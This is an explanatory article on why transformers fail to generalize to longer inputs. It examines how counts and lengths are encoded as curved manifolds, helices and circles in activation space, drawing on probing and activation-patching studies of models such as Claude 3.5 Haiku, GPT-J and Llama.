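# How internal state representations break down beyond the training range, and whether this explains length-generalization failure in transformers

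## State representations and the failure on longer inputs

A model generalizes to longer lengths when it performs correctly on inputs that are longer, are more deeply nested or contain more items to count than any in its training data. Researchers measure this length generalization by training a network on short problems, such as ten-digit additions, and testing it on longer ones, such as twenty-digit additions. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, often fail these tests on tasks that look trivial. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained small transformers to count up to 50 identical letters. Several versions reached perfect accuracy on that range, but every version scored zero on strings of 51 to 100 letters, even though the training data also included the number words up to 100 in order.

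One explanation is that the network fails because training shaped its internal representation of the count only for values up to 50. The same explanation could apply to the depth of nested brackets or the arrangement of objects in a puzzle. To judge it, we need to know something about what happens inside a transformer and be precise about what "longer" means.

### Inside a transformer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single brackets. One Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so that, in a simplified form of the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding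 AI from the Inside*, a layer takes the vector h to

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. In a model that generates text, each position gives a weight aᵢ to itself and to every earlier position, and receives the sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a vector computed from position i. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the result is a weighted average. This makes counting difficult, because eighty identical letters have the same average as fifty. To determine the count, the network needs another signal, such as position information or a distinctive first token. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

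Layer normalization rescales the vector to a standard size, usually before each of these steps, so a network cannot simply store a count as the vector's overall length. If one component grows with the count while the rest stay fixed, the rescaled vector turns towards a fixed direction, and each further increase in the count changes it less. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. The later layers and this matrix form the readout, which turns an internal state into an answer.

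Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) observe in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that, apart from position signals, a fixed set of weights defines a function on sequences of any length. A model that learned the right procedure from short sequences would therefore apply it to long ones. They trained a transformer to write out the numbers from a to b in runs of up to 50, and it then handled runs of 100 almost perfectly. In their task, however, the latest number is already in the text, so the model only has to add one to it and check whether to stop. A model that must report how many letters it has read has to keep the count in its internal state.

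### States and the curves they trace

That tally is an example of a state: what a task requires the model to carry forward from the input so far. The pattern of activations that encodes it is the state representation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives the idea a mathematical form. A representation is a map φ that sends each value z of a concept to its own point in activation space. The whole activation vector is then

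x = φ(z) + η(ξ),

where η(ξ) covers everything else that the vector encodes. If φ is continuous, its image is a manifold: an interval of values becomes a curve, and a circle of values becomes a loop. A count takes only whole-number values, so its state manifold is strictly a row of points along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes such a curve for the number of characters in a line of text. It twists through six dimensions of the residual stream, and from some angles it resembles a helix.

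The trained range is the set of lengths, depths or counts that occurred in training. For large pretrained models, people outside the developer usually don't know this range. Beyond it, the curve formed by the state representations may become distorted, meaning that its shape, spacing or location changes. In collapse, different states acquire nearly the same representation. In drift, representations gradually move away from the region that training covered as steps accumulate. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports something like drift in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. At extreme lengths, repeated updates degraded the states that later steps needed.

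### Three kinds of "longer"

An input can have more tokens, deeper nesting or larger counts than the training data without exceeding it in all three. The bracket string (()) repeated 250 times has 1,000 tokens, but its depth never exceeds 2. If a model learned to check whether brackets match from 100-token strings with nesting up to depth 2, this string would be ten times longer than its training inputs but no deeper. If the task were instead to report how many brackets had opened, the count would reach 500. Conversely, a string of thirty opening brackets followed by thirty closing ones has only 60 tokens but reaches a depth of 30.

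With one kind of bracket, the model only needs to track the nesting depth, a counter that goes up and down. With both round and square brackets, it must also track which kinds are open and in what order. At depth d there are 2^d possibilities, so there are four at depth 2 and over a billion at depth 30.

Chang and Bisk tested longer inputs and larger counts separately. In their selective counting task, the model reports at each position how many times that position's letter has occurred so far, in strings made up of ten different letters. The test strings were longer than any in training, but no letter occurred more than ten times in either. In another task, a single letter occurred at most 50 times in training and 51 to 100 times in testing. The four-layer models that did well on one task did badly on the other. With no position signal, the best of five training runs scored 100% on selective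 counting and 46.1% on the larger counts. With rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors compared in attention according to their positions, the scores were 52.5% and 98.9%.

In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) report a similar split between length and depth. In their experiments, rotary encoding restored performance on longer inputs (59.8%), while extra training on the correct intermediate states restored it on deeper ones (66.7%). Failures on longer inputs may therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one is weak evidence about the others.

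### Reading and editing a state

Researchers use probes to read a model's internal states. A linear probe for a count computes ŷ = w·h + b from the activation vector h, with w and b fitted on examples whose true count is known. Good accuracy on new examples means that h encodes the count in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A more flexible probe might compute the count itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and training the same probe on random labels as a control.

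Distances between states show the curve more directly. Comparing the average activations for counts of 80 and 81 shows whether they are further apart than activations from different runs with the same count. The distance from the state for 80 to the nearest state in the trained range shows whether the curve has left the region occupied by states in that range.

A causal intervention edits a model's activations and then lets the model finish its computation. The most common form is activation patching, also called an activation swap. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copying an activation from the first run into the same layer and position of the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was sufficient, in that context, to produce the new answer. An edit can also follow the manifold itself. Modell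 shifted the year that Llama 2-7b gave for a song, film or book by adding vectors that traced the model's curve for release dates.

### Five points of failure

Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that for states outside the trained range φ no longer gives the readout something it can use, and that this causes the wrong answers. If so, replacing the faulty representation with a sound one of the same state, and changing nothing else, should restore the right answer. A curve that bends past 50 would be a curiosity unless the bend also produced the errors. Between the input and the answer a model can fail at five points:

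1. The network has no code for the new states. Training may have produced something like a separate entry for each count up to 50, without any pattern that supplies an entry for 51.
2. The new states have distinct codes, but these lie in a region of activation space that never occurred in training, and the readout turns them into wrong answers.
3. Neighbouring states come too close together for the readout to tell them apart.
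4. The network never learned a reusable update rule, such as "add one for each letter", and so never computes the right state.
5. The network computes the right state, but later layers ignore or overwrite it, and it does not reach the answer.

Only points 1 to 3 are breakdowns of the representation itself. The other two are rival explanations, and both have supporting evidence. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) measured how far transformers share a mechanism across sequence lengths. Models with a high degree of sharing generalized to longer sequences, while those that had in effect learned each length separately failed. Evidence for the undelivered state comes from *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), which asked seven language models how many items a list contained. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered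 the true number in 85 to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a probe fitted on shuffled labels.

Suppose a model trained on counts up to 50 is given a string of 80 letters. It could fail for the trivial reason that it never produced the word "80" in training, or that it was never trained on the later position IDs, the integers that mark each token's place. To rule out both causes, Chang and Bisk put a starting number before the letters, so that a string beginning with 45 counts on from there, and started the position IDs at a random value. Only the number of letters is then new at test.

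For the swap in the table below, the experimenter takes the part of the 80-letter run's activation vector that encodes the tally and inserts it at the same layer of a 30-letter run.

| Failure | Probe | Distances | Swap into the 30-letter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No code | Even a probe fitted on counts up to 100 cannot tell 80 from 70 or 90 | Order along the curve breaks off just past 50 | An answer unrelated to 80 |
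| 2. Unfamiliar region | A probe fitted on counts up to 100 reads 80 | Neighbours keep their spacing, but lie far from all the states for 1 to 50 | A wrong answer; the error travels with the state |
| 3. Crowding | A reading near 80, often off by several | The gap between 80 and 81 shrinks to the size of the noise | An answer near 80; the state for 81 has the same effect |
| 4. No reusable rule | A probe fitted on counts up to 50 gives a definite wrong count, say 47 | The state sits on the trained part of the curve, beside another count | 47: the readout works, on the wrong state |
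| 5. Undelivered state | A reading of 80 | Ordinary spacing and location | Still 30 |

Real cases will be harder to classify. A missing code and crowding both leave states that a probe confuses with one another. The main difference is that crowding should build up gradually, perhaps starting below 50, whereas a missing code causes a sudden break at the edge of the training range. With an unfamiliar region or an undelivered state, a probe can read the count but the answer is wrong, and only the swap can distinguish the two.

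The result also depends on how much of the vector is swapped. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, edited the direction from which a probe decoded the count at the final token of six language models, and the answer stayed the same at nearly every site. Swapping the entire vector at the last layer did transfer the first token of the answer. But by then the vector already contains the answer, so this swap is weak evidence about the count.

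Whether a state lies outside the trained range depends on which state the network carries. A network that kept a running total, adding one at each letter, would reach no new state in this test, because totals up to 100 occurred in training. A network that tallied all the letters at once and then added the starting number would reach a tally of 80 for the first time. A useful control is a string that starts at 45 and has 35 letters, which also ends at 80 but has a tally well inside the trained range. Its state can be copied into the run on the long string at the layer where the total first becomes readable. If the network then answers 80, the code for the total and the readout both work, and the fault lies in the steps before them.

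### Two traps in reading a probe

A probe has its own training range, separate from the model's. Suppose a network places the count n on a circle, at the point (sin 1.8n°, cos 1.8n°). Counts from 0 to 50 fill a quarter of the circle, and the linear formula 25 + 25(sin 1.8n° − cos 1.8n°) recovers them to within about one. At a true count of 80 the same formula gives 60, and at 100 it gives 50. The points for 80 and 81 are still exactly as far apart as those for 20 and 21, so the representation has not collapsed or lost its regular spacing. The error comes from applying a linear formula to a curve beyond the range where it fits. Ait Hou and colleagues saw readings flatten in this way in a pretrained model, where a probe fitted on lists of 3 to 10 items gave about 9.9 for every longer list.

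Fitting the probe on counts up to 100 removes this error but can lead to the opposite one. The new probe is trained on states that the model's readout never had to handle, so its success shows that the count is present, but not whether the model can use it. The two probes test different things, so a study of the trained range needs both.

The other mistake is to assume that the model uses whatever a probe can find. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed this. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count up to ten objects, and compared probes with activation swaps at each layer. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping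 those patches' activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, a probe could read little from the same patches, yet copying the activations of one of them from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though an object already stood at that spot. A probe alone would have pointed to the wrong layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a related gap in language models. It split activations into separate features and showed that removing features used by both the probe and the model changed the output far more often than removing the same number used only by the probe.

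One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe found is to delete it. Subtracting (h·w/‖w‖²)w from the activation vector h removes its component along the probe's direction w. If performance then drops, the model probably depended on that component, though the deletion may have damaged other information as well. If performance doesn't change, the result is inconclusive, as Barez and colleagues point out, because a second copy of the information may have preserved the behaviour.

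Interpreting the shape of a state manifold requires the same caution. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen places numbers on a curved manifold but compares them along a single straight direction. Distortion of the curve in other directions need not affect the comparison.

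## How a count is encoded and which encodings can continue past training

A network that handles counts up to 50 must encode them somehow, and the form of that encoding limits what the network can do at 51. The most detailed measurements of such an encoding come from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line of text.

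### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. Anthropic's researchers stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped each passage at a fixed width, breaking at the last word boundary that fit. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line of a passage, Claude predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

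The state in this task is the number of characters since the last line break. The text never contains this number, and tokens differ in length, so the model has to add up the token lengths. In one example, the line width is 50 characters, and the line so far, which ends in "also called", has 42. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would grow to 51, so the correct next token is a line break.

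A linear probe after layer 1 recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that the fit accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. The states nevertheless don't lie along a straight line. The researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It took six directions to account for 95% of the variance, whereas one would account for all of it if the points lay on a straight line.

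The researchers also split the activations into features, which are directions chosen so that only a few are active on any one token. Ten of these features respond to the character count, each over a limited range. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and the next between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. The ranges widen as the count grows, which suggests that the encoding is coarser at 140 characters than at 20. Classifiers predicting the exact count had a root-mean-square error of about 5 characters.

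To use the count, the model must compare it with the line width, which it encodes on the line-break tokens along a second curve. Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, make this comparison. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier tokens' vectors by another, and attends most to the earlier tokens whose results align best with the current token's. In the residual stream, the cosine between the directions for a count and for the same line width never exceeds about 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Inside one "boundary head", the matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, at a cosine close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break most strongly when the current line is nearly full.

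A single boundary head produces similar output with 5 characters left in the line and with 17, but several heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity. Their summed output traces a curve as the number of characters left changes, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a true line break above another token 91% of the time.

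Two interventions show that Claude uses the count's curve. When the researchers erased the count's subspace at one early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then edited the "aluminum" example at the last two tokens in three early layers, subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to alter whether Claude broke the line.

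All these measurements stop at 150 characters. The paper describes the boundary head's method as working for arbitrary line widths, but its plots of the rotation only cover widths of 40 to 150. It is also unclear whether the trained range ends at 150, because the maximum line length in Claude's training data is not public. The study shows how a count code works where the model performs well, but any account of how the code behaves on longer lines is still an inference.

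### Why the code is curved

A useful code must keep neighbouring counts further apart than the noise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. If the network instead placed the counts along a single ray, either the steps would have to be tiny or the vectors for large counts would have to be very long. Layer normalization rules out long vectors because it removes differences in length. According to the paper, a rescaled ray covers at most π radians (180°) of angle, however far it originally extended. Bending the line into a curve through a few more dimensions makes room for more counts without lengthening the vectors.

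Adding a second, faster circle to the encoding moves neighbouring counts further apart. If 150 counts are spaced evenly around a single circle of radius 1, neighbours are 2.4° apart, a distance of 0.042. If each count also advances ten times as fast around a second circle, in two more dimensions, and both circles are shrunk so that the whole vector still has length 1, the distance between neighbours rises to 0.30, about seven times as much.

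The drawback is that distance no longer grows steadily with the difference between counts. In this example, the distance is 1.42 for counts that differ by 7 but only 0.44 for counts that differ by 15, because the fast circle has returned to the same place. Claude's curve has similar ripples. As two counts move apart, their similarity falls, becomes negative and then rises again. The researchers also produced ripples without a language model, by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

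Encoding counts on a curve also lets the boundary head compare a count with a width. A matrix can rotate a circle so that every point moves to the next one's position. In a one-dimensional code, a matrix can only stretch, shrink or flip the values, and the product of a count and a width keeps growing instead of peaking where the two match.

### The same curve in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech, repeats the measurements on open-weight models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. GPT-2 models of all sizes predicted the line breaks poorly, at 12.3% to 19.7%. Pythia-410m, although smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 63.8%, and the Gemma-2 models reached 71.1% to 78.1%. T-Tech attributes the difference more to training text than to size.

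The better models had clearer curves. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe for the count peaked at an R² of 0.79, in layer 5, and three dimensions held 97.1% of the variance of the averages. In the GPT-2 model T-Tech probed, the figures were 0.36 and 78.8%. T-Tech also found features that each respond to a limited stretch of the line, with peaks spread over nearly the whole range. The team did no interventions, so these results alone don't show that the models use the curves.

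In Llama and Qwen3-8B, the curve seems to turn once in about 155 characters. This could indicate a periodic code, or it may reflect the width of the test lines. T-Tech measured only lines of 150 characters, and principal component analysis tends to turn any smooth curve into waves that fit the interval under study.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama's curve further in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Erasing the curve's three main dimensions raised the average line-break error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, so Llama depends on the curve. They then compared the activations with an ideal helix, a circle of period 155 combined with a steady climb. The helix accounted for 69% of the variance across individual tokens for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the activations did not make a second turn.

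This counts against a periodic code that keeps turning, but it doesn't show that the state representation collapsed. Todd and colleagues fitted the three probe directions on lines of at most 150 characters, and the curve may continue in directions those probes miss. Llama's training text probably also contained longer lines, so 150 characters is the limit of the probes' training range but not necessarily of the model's.

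### Separate vectors and straight lines

A code's behavior beyond the largest count in training depends partly on its geometry, and we can work out that behavior for simple cases. The calculations below describe ideal codes, not measurements of a network. They assume that training covers counts up to 50 and that the code works perfectly on those counts.

The simplest encoding is a table with a separate vector for each value. For the counts 1, 2 and 3, the vectors might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is the same distance apart, √2, so the distances don't show that 2 lies between 1 and 3. Training on these three counts doesn't determine the vector for 4, even if the network has room for one. A rule for adding one would consist of separate links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, with no link from 3 to 4.

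A linear code has a formula for every count:

h(n) = n·v + b,

where v is the step for one more item and b is everything else in the vector. If training produced exact steps up to 50, the same step gives a point for 51, 80 or 1,000. The difficulty comes with normalization. Suppose b is perpendicular to v and r times as long. After rescaling, only the direction of h matters, and its angle from b is θ(n) = arctan(n/r). The angle between neighbouring counts is then

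θ(n+1) − θ(n) = arctan( r / (r² + n(n+1)) ),

which is close to r/n² (in radians) once n is much larger than r. Doubling a large count therefore cuts the spacing to about a quarter. With r = 50, the counts from 0 to 50 take up 45°, and all larger counts, however many there are, share the other 45°.

The table shows the angle in degrees between the encodings of n and n+1 for two linear codes and a circular code that repeats every 100 counts.

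| Code | n = 0 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, r = 50 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| Linear, r = 500 | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.070 |
| Circle, period 100 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A larger r keeps the spacing nearly even for longer, but makes the initial steps ten times smaller. Whether a linear code still works at counts of 80 or 400 depends on how much noise the readout can tolerate. If the code fails, it fails gradually as the encodings of successive counts get closer together, with no abrupt change at the last trained value.

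### Circles and the number helix

A periodic code places the count n at

h(n) = (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T),

where T is the period. The vector always has length 1, so in this ideal case normalization does no harm. Adding one always means the same rotation, 3.6° for a period of 100, whether the count is 20 or 80. But the code repeats. With a period of 100, the counts 3 and 103 have exactly the same representation.

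A code made from several circles repeats only when all of them return to the start at once. Periods of 7, 9 and 10 give 630 different codes, but periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 give only 100, because the shorter periods all divide the longest one. The counts 3 and 103 therefore get the same code.

The readout may receive points that did not occur in training even before the code repeats. Training counts from 0 to 50 cover every position on a circle of period 10, but only half of a circle of period 100. The code with period 100 continues correctly to 80, but that point lies in the other half of the circle, where a readout fitted only to the training counts could give a wrong answer.

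In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, and found a code with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Their formula for a number's vector combines a circle for each period with one linear component, which makes it a generalized helix. To add 27 and 45 on the circle of period 100, a network can add the angles 97.2° and 162° to get 259.2°, the angle for 72. Adding 60 and 43 the same way gives 370.8°, which is the same direction as 10.8°, the angle for 3. In this formula, only the linear component separates 103 from 3.

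Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula by using it to predict GPT-J's activation for one number, then inserting that prediction while GPT-J solved a problem with another number. This raised the score of the answer that matched the inserted number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The circles without the linear component raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. Erasing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as erasing the number's whole activation vector. GPT-J therefore uses something close to the helix, and relies mostly on its circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network combines angles through trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that step.

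They also tested whether a straight line was enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, added pairs of numbers along it and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error along the line is enough to turn 72 into 71 or 73, whereas 72 and 73 are 36° apart on a circle of period 10.

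GPT-J's errors are consistent with this encoding. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Numbers that differ by 10 occupy the same points on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle of period 100 and the linear component distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out mistakes in carrying as the cause. They found that GPT-J's scores for the possible answers usually rise and fall with a period of 10, which favours the numbers 10 above and below the correct one.

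None of this shows that the helix continues past its trained range. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, and it roughly predicted the positions of 3, 13 and so on up to 93. But each of these numbers had fitted neighbours on both sides, so this tested interpolation. GPT-J's vectors jump between 99 and 100 along their main direction of variation, which suggests a separate code for three-digit numbers. Those numbers were almost certainly common in its training text, so the jump isn't a failure to extrapolate, but it does show that a formula can fit every number up to 99 and still be wrong about 100.

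The numbers in these problems also differ from a running count because each of the two inputs is a single token with its own learned vector. The helix describes how these vectors are arranged, and a token missing from training would not automatically fall on it. The network must, however, compute its representation of the sum from the two inputs. A reusable rotation could in principle produce sums that never occurred in training, but the experiments did not test any such sums.

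Todd and colleagues came closer to such a test. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" and grouped them by the number of the month plus the offset, here 6 + 4 = 10. They trained small add-on modules on sums up to 24. One module learned from the correct answers, while another learned only to place the month and the offset on ideal circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. On sums from 49 to 96, the original model scored 27.4%, the module trained on answers 30.7%, and the one trained on circles 67.9%. A larger module trained on answers reached 58.6%. Overall accuracy was 73.3% with circles as the target and 60.5% with evenly spaced points on a line.

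These results suggest that periodic targets work better beyond the fine-tuning range, although Llama's original training surely included larger numbers. They don't show that cleaner circles alone produced the gain. The four circles repeat every 20 counts, so offsets of 27 and 47 have the same ideal positions on them. But 27 months after June is September and 47 months after is May, so the correct answers must depend on information elsewhere in the vector. In support of this, when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circle coordinates into the original model, its overall accuracy rose just from 36.3% to 37.3%.

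### Bounded curves

A curve like the one for line lengths need not follow any formula beyond the range of values it was trained on. The quarter circle described earlier places n at (sin 1.8n°, cos 1.8n°) for counts from 0 to 50. Beyond 50, it could continue round the circle, leave along a straight line, or stop at the last point. All three continuations fit the training data, so we cannot predict from the shape up to 50 which one will occur. After rescaling, the states for 80 and 81 would be 1.8° apart on the circle, about 0.9° apart on the line, and identical if the curve stopped.

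Training a curve to be more regular doesn't settle the question either. Todd and colleagues also trained Llama to place character counts on an ideal helix, using lines of up to 150 characters. Within that range, the share of variance explained by the helix rose from 69% to 93%. Over counts from 20 to 300, it rose only from 18% to 34%. The average line-break error on widths up to 300 still fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, but that average includes the trained widths, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from longer lines. The 34% figure has the same limitation as before, because the probes covered only counts up to 150.

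How a bounded curve continues depends on the components that compute it. In Claude, several attention heads in the first layer build the count together. Each attends to the last line break for some number of tokens, then spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens. As its attention to the line break fades, the head's output changes with the length of the line. Once the head no longer attends to the line break, its output represents a fixed count, apart from a correction for unusually long or short tokens. For one head, which attends to the line break for about 4 tokens and then spreads its attention over up to 8, that count is roughly 48 characters, or 12 tokens at 4 characters each. Other heads cover different distances, and five of them together predict the count with an R² of 0.93.

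If Claude had only these heads, the curve would stop advancing at some line length, because every head would give nearly the same output for any line longer than the longest window, and the states would become nearly identical. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate and might postpone that point. This is an inference from the mechanism, and testing it would require lines longer than the 150 characters the study used.

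## What happens to the count when a language model loses it

Anthropic's researchers measured Claude's count of the characters in a line while Claude was tracking it well. To see what happens when a model loses count, researchers have to push the model until it fails. Dai and Fan did this with 205 language models by asking each one how many times a letter occurred in a string such as "a, a, a, a".

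### Where counting stops

Dai and Fan started with a string of one letter, added one letter at a time up to a maximum of 3,000, and marked a reply right only if the count was exact. They tested some models with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 296 runs. In 284 of these, the model got at least one longer string right after its first mistake, so the first mistake is a poor measure of where counting stops. They instead defined a model's counting capacity as the length that best divides the whole run into a part where most answers are right and a part where most are wrong.

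Suppose a model was right on c₁ of the n₁ lengths up to a possible dividing point, and on c₂ of the n₂ lengths beyond it. With p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂, the log-likelihood of the record is

ℓ = c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The capacity is the boundary with the highest ℓ, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Dai and Fan accept a boundary only if using two rates instead of one raises ℓ by more than ln n, where n is the number of lengths tested. For example, if a model gets 49 of the first 50 lengths right and 5 of the next 50, a boundary at 50 gives ℓ ≈ −21, while a single rate of 54% gives ℓ ≈ −69. The difference of 48 is far above the threshold of ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

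Every run that reached a clear result had such a boundary. The median boundary was 50 letters and the highest was 627. The median model stopped counting after 0.045% of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Dai and Fan compared models by release year and found that the median capacity had grown 1.6-fold while context windows had grown about 80-fold.

Accuracy typically fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the capacity. In pooled repeat scans, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 80% of the time at 98 letters but only 20% at 107. Some models declined more slowly, and two scans of the same model could differ by 20 to 30%, but the boundary was in nearly the same place in most repeat scans.

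Simple crowding would not produce such a sharp drop. In the linear code described earlier, the gap between neighbouring counts shrinks as 1/n² once n is large. Suppose the readout picks the nearest count, and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong at every length. An answer is then right when the noise is smaller than half a gap. Accuracy falls from 80% to 20% when the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, which happens at a count 2.25 times as large. A model that was right 80% of the time at 50 letters would fall to 20% at about 112, whereas the measured models would typically fall to 20% by about 55. However, many of them wrote out some reasoning first, so their boundaries don't necessarily reflect a single internal state.

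### Errors of exactly 100

Past the boundary, the wrong answers follow two patterns. Some are round numbers that recur whatever the true count is. Others miss the true count by a fixed amount, usually a few letters, but often 50 or 100 in strings of more than about a hundred letters. In one scan, the boundary for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 367 letters. Of its 56 replies past that point, 9 were correct and 32 were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was correct in 49 of the 56.

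Dai and Fan tested whether Gemini's answers were 100 too low because it made a mistake writing out the number. When they asked for the answer in words, 31 of 62 errors were still exactly 100 too low, and when they asked for the digits separately, 42 of 58 were. When they asked for only the last digit, Gemini was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479. The error therefore arises before the final answer. It could still be a mistake in the reasoning text, because Gemini wrote a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning before answering.

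A periodic code might explain these errors, but this is conjecture. In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to number vectors, 197 and 297 have the same position on every circle and differ only in the linear component. A network that lost this component could be wrong by exactly 100 and still get the last digit right. Errors of 50 don't fit as well, because numbers 50 apart are on opposite sides of the circle with period 100. A simpler possibility is that the model counts in blocks as it reasons and skips a block.

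Results from open-weight models, whose activations researchers can examine, give the idea little support. When Gemma-4-26b answered without reasoning, its most common error was an answer exactly ten too low (11 of 49 errors), which resembles GPT-J's mistakes in addition. Dai and Fan then tested whether the circle with period 10 plays a causal role in six open models. Rotating the state along this circle should have changed the last digit by a chosen amount. In each model, the rotation changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 trials, and never to the predicted digit.

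### Reading the count past the boundary

The six models have 20 to 120 billion parameters and lose count at 32 to 75 letters. Dai and Fan fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, at four depths, using only lengths below each model's boundary. They used ridge regression, which chooses the probe's weights w to minimize

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α‖w‖².

Here y is the true count, ŷ is the probe's reading, and the second term keeps the weights small. On counts left out of the fit, R² was at least 0.94 at every depth. At the best depth, the readings rounded to the true count for 69 to 96% of the strings. In every model, the readings were more accurate in the early layers than at the end.

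Below the capacity, the reading from these same probes rises by about one per letter. On strings up to 20% longer than the capacity, the reading at the earliest of the four depths rose by only 0.32 to 0.51 per letter in five models, and by 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, it fell by 0.33 to 1.69 per letter in all six. For a hypothetical model with a capacity of 50 and slopes of 0.4 and −1, ten more letters would raise the early reading from 50 to 54 and lower the late one from 50 to 40. At every depth, the reading matched the exact count for at most 11% of these longer strings.

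Dai and Fan call this "latent-space collapse", meaning that the early layers still carry a weakened signal of how large the count is, but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer. Collapse can also mean that different states have nearly the same representation. Showing that would require comparing the distances between states, and a probe only measures where they lie along one direction.

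A linear probe's reading can fall even when the states haven't merged. In the earlier example of a circular code, the reading also rises more slowly and then falls beyond the probe's training range, although the states stay evenly spaced. A linear probe would produce the same pattern on any code that keeps curving.

### Why a probe goes flat

Ait Hou and colleagues found a more extreme case in Qwen2.5-32B, and the model's own answers help to explain it. The probe they fitted on lists of 3 to 10 items, mentioned earlier, gave about 9.9 for every longer list. But when they fitted a probe on every length except one, it identified the missing length more than 70% of the time, whether that was 11, 12, 13 or 14. The states for these lengths must therefore be distinct and lie in a usable order.

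If the states lay on a straight line, the penalty in ridge regression could not alone produce a plateau at 10. The penalty pulls readings towards the average length in the fit, here 6.5, and on a straight line it would multiply every distance from 6.5 by the same factor. For a ten-item list to get a reading of at least 9.5, which rounds to 10, that factor must be at least 3/3.5, or about 0.86. A 15-item list would then get a reading of about 13.8 or more.

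A table with a separate, perpendicular vector for each length would not produce the plateau either. The probe would give no weight to the vectors for new lengths, so it would output 6.5 for all of them. The plateau suggests that the states for 11 to 15 share whatever distinguishes 10 from the shorter lengths, and differ from one another in directions that did not help the probe during training. States along a curve that bends away from the probe's direction would show this pattern. Ait Hou and colleagues likewise conclude that the network has no single straight direction for list length that continues indefinitely.

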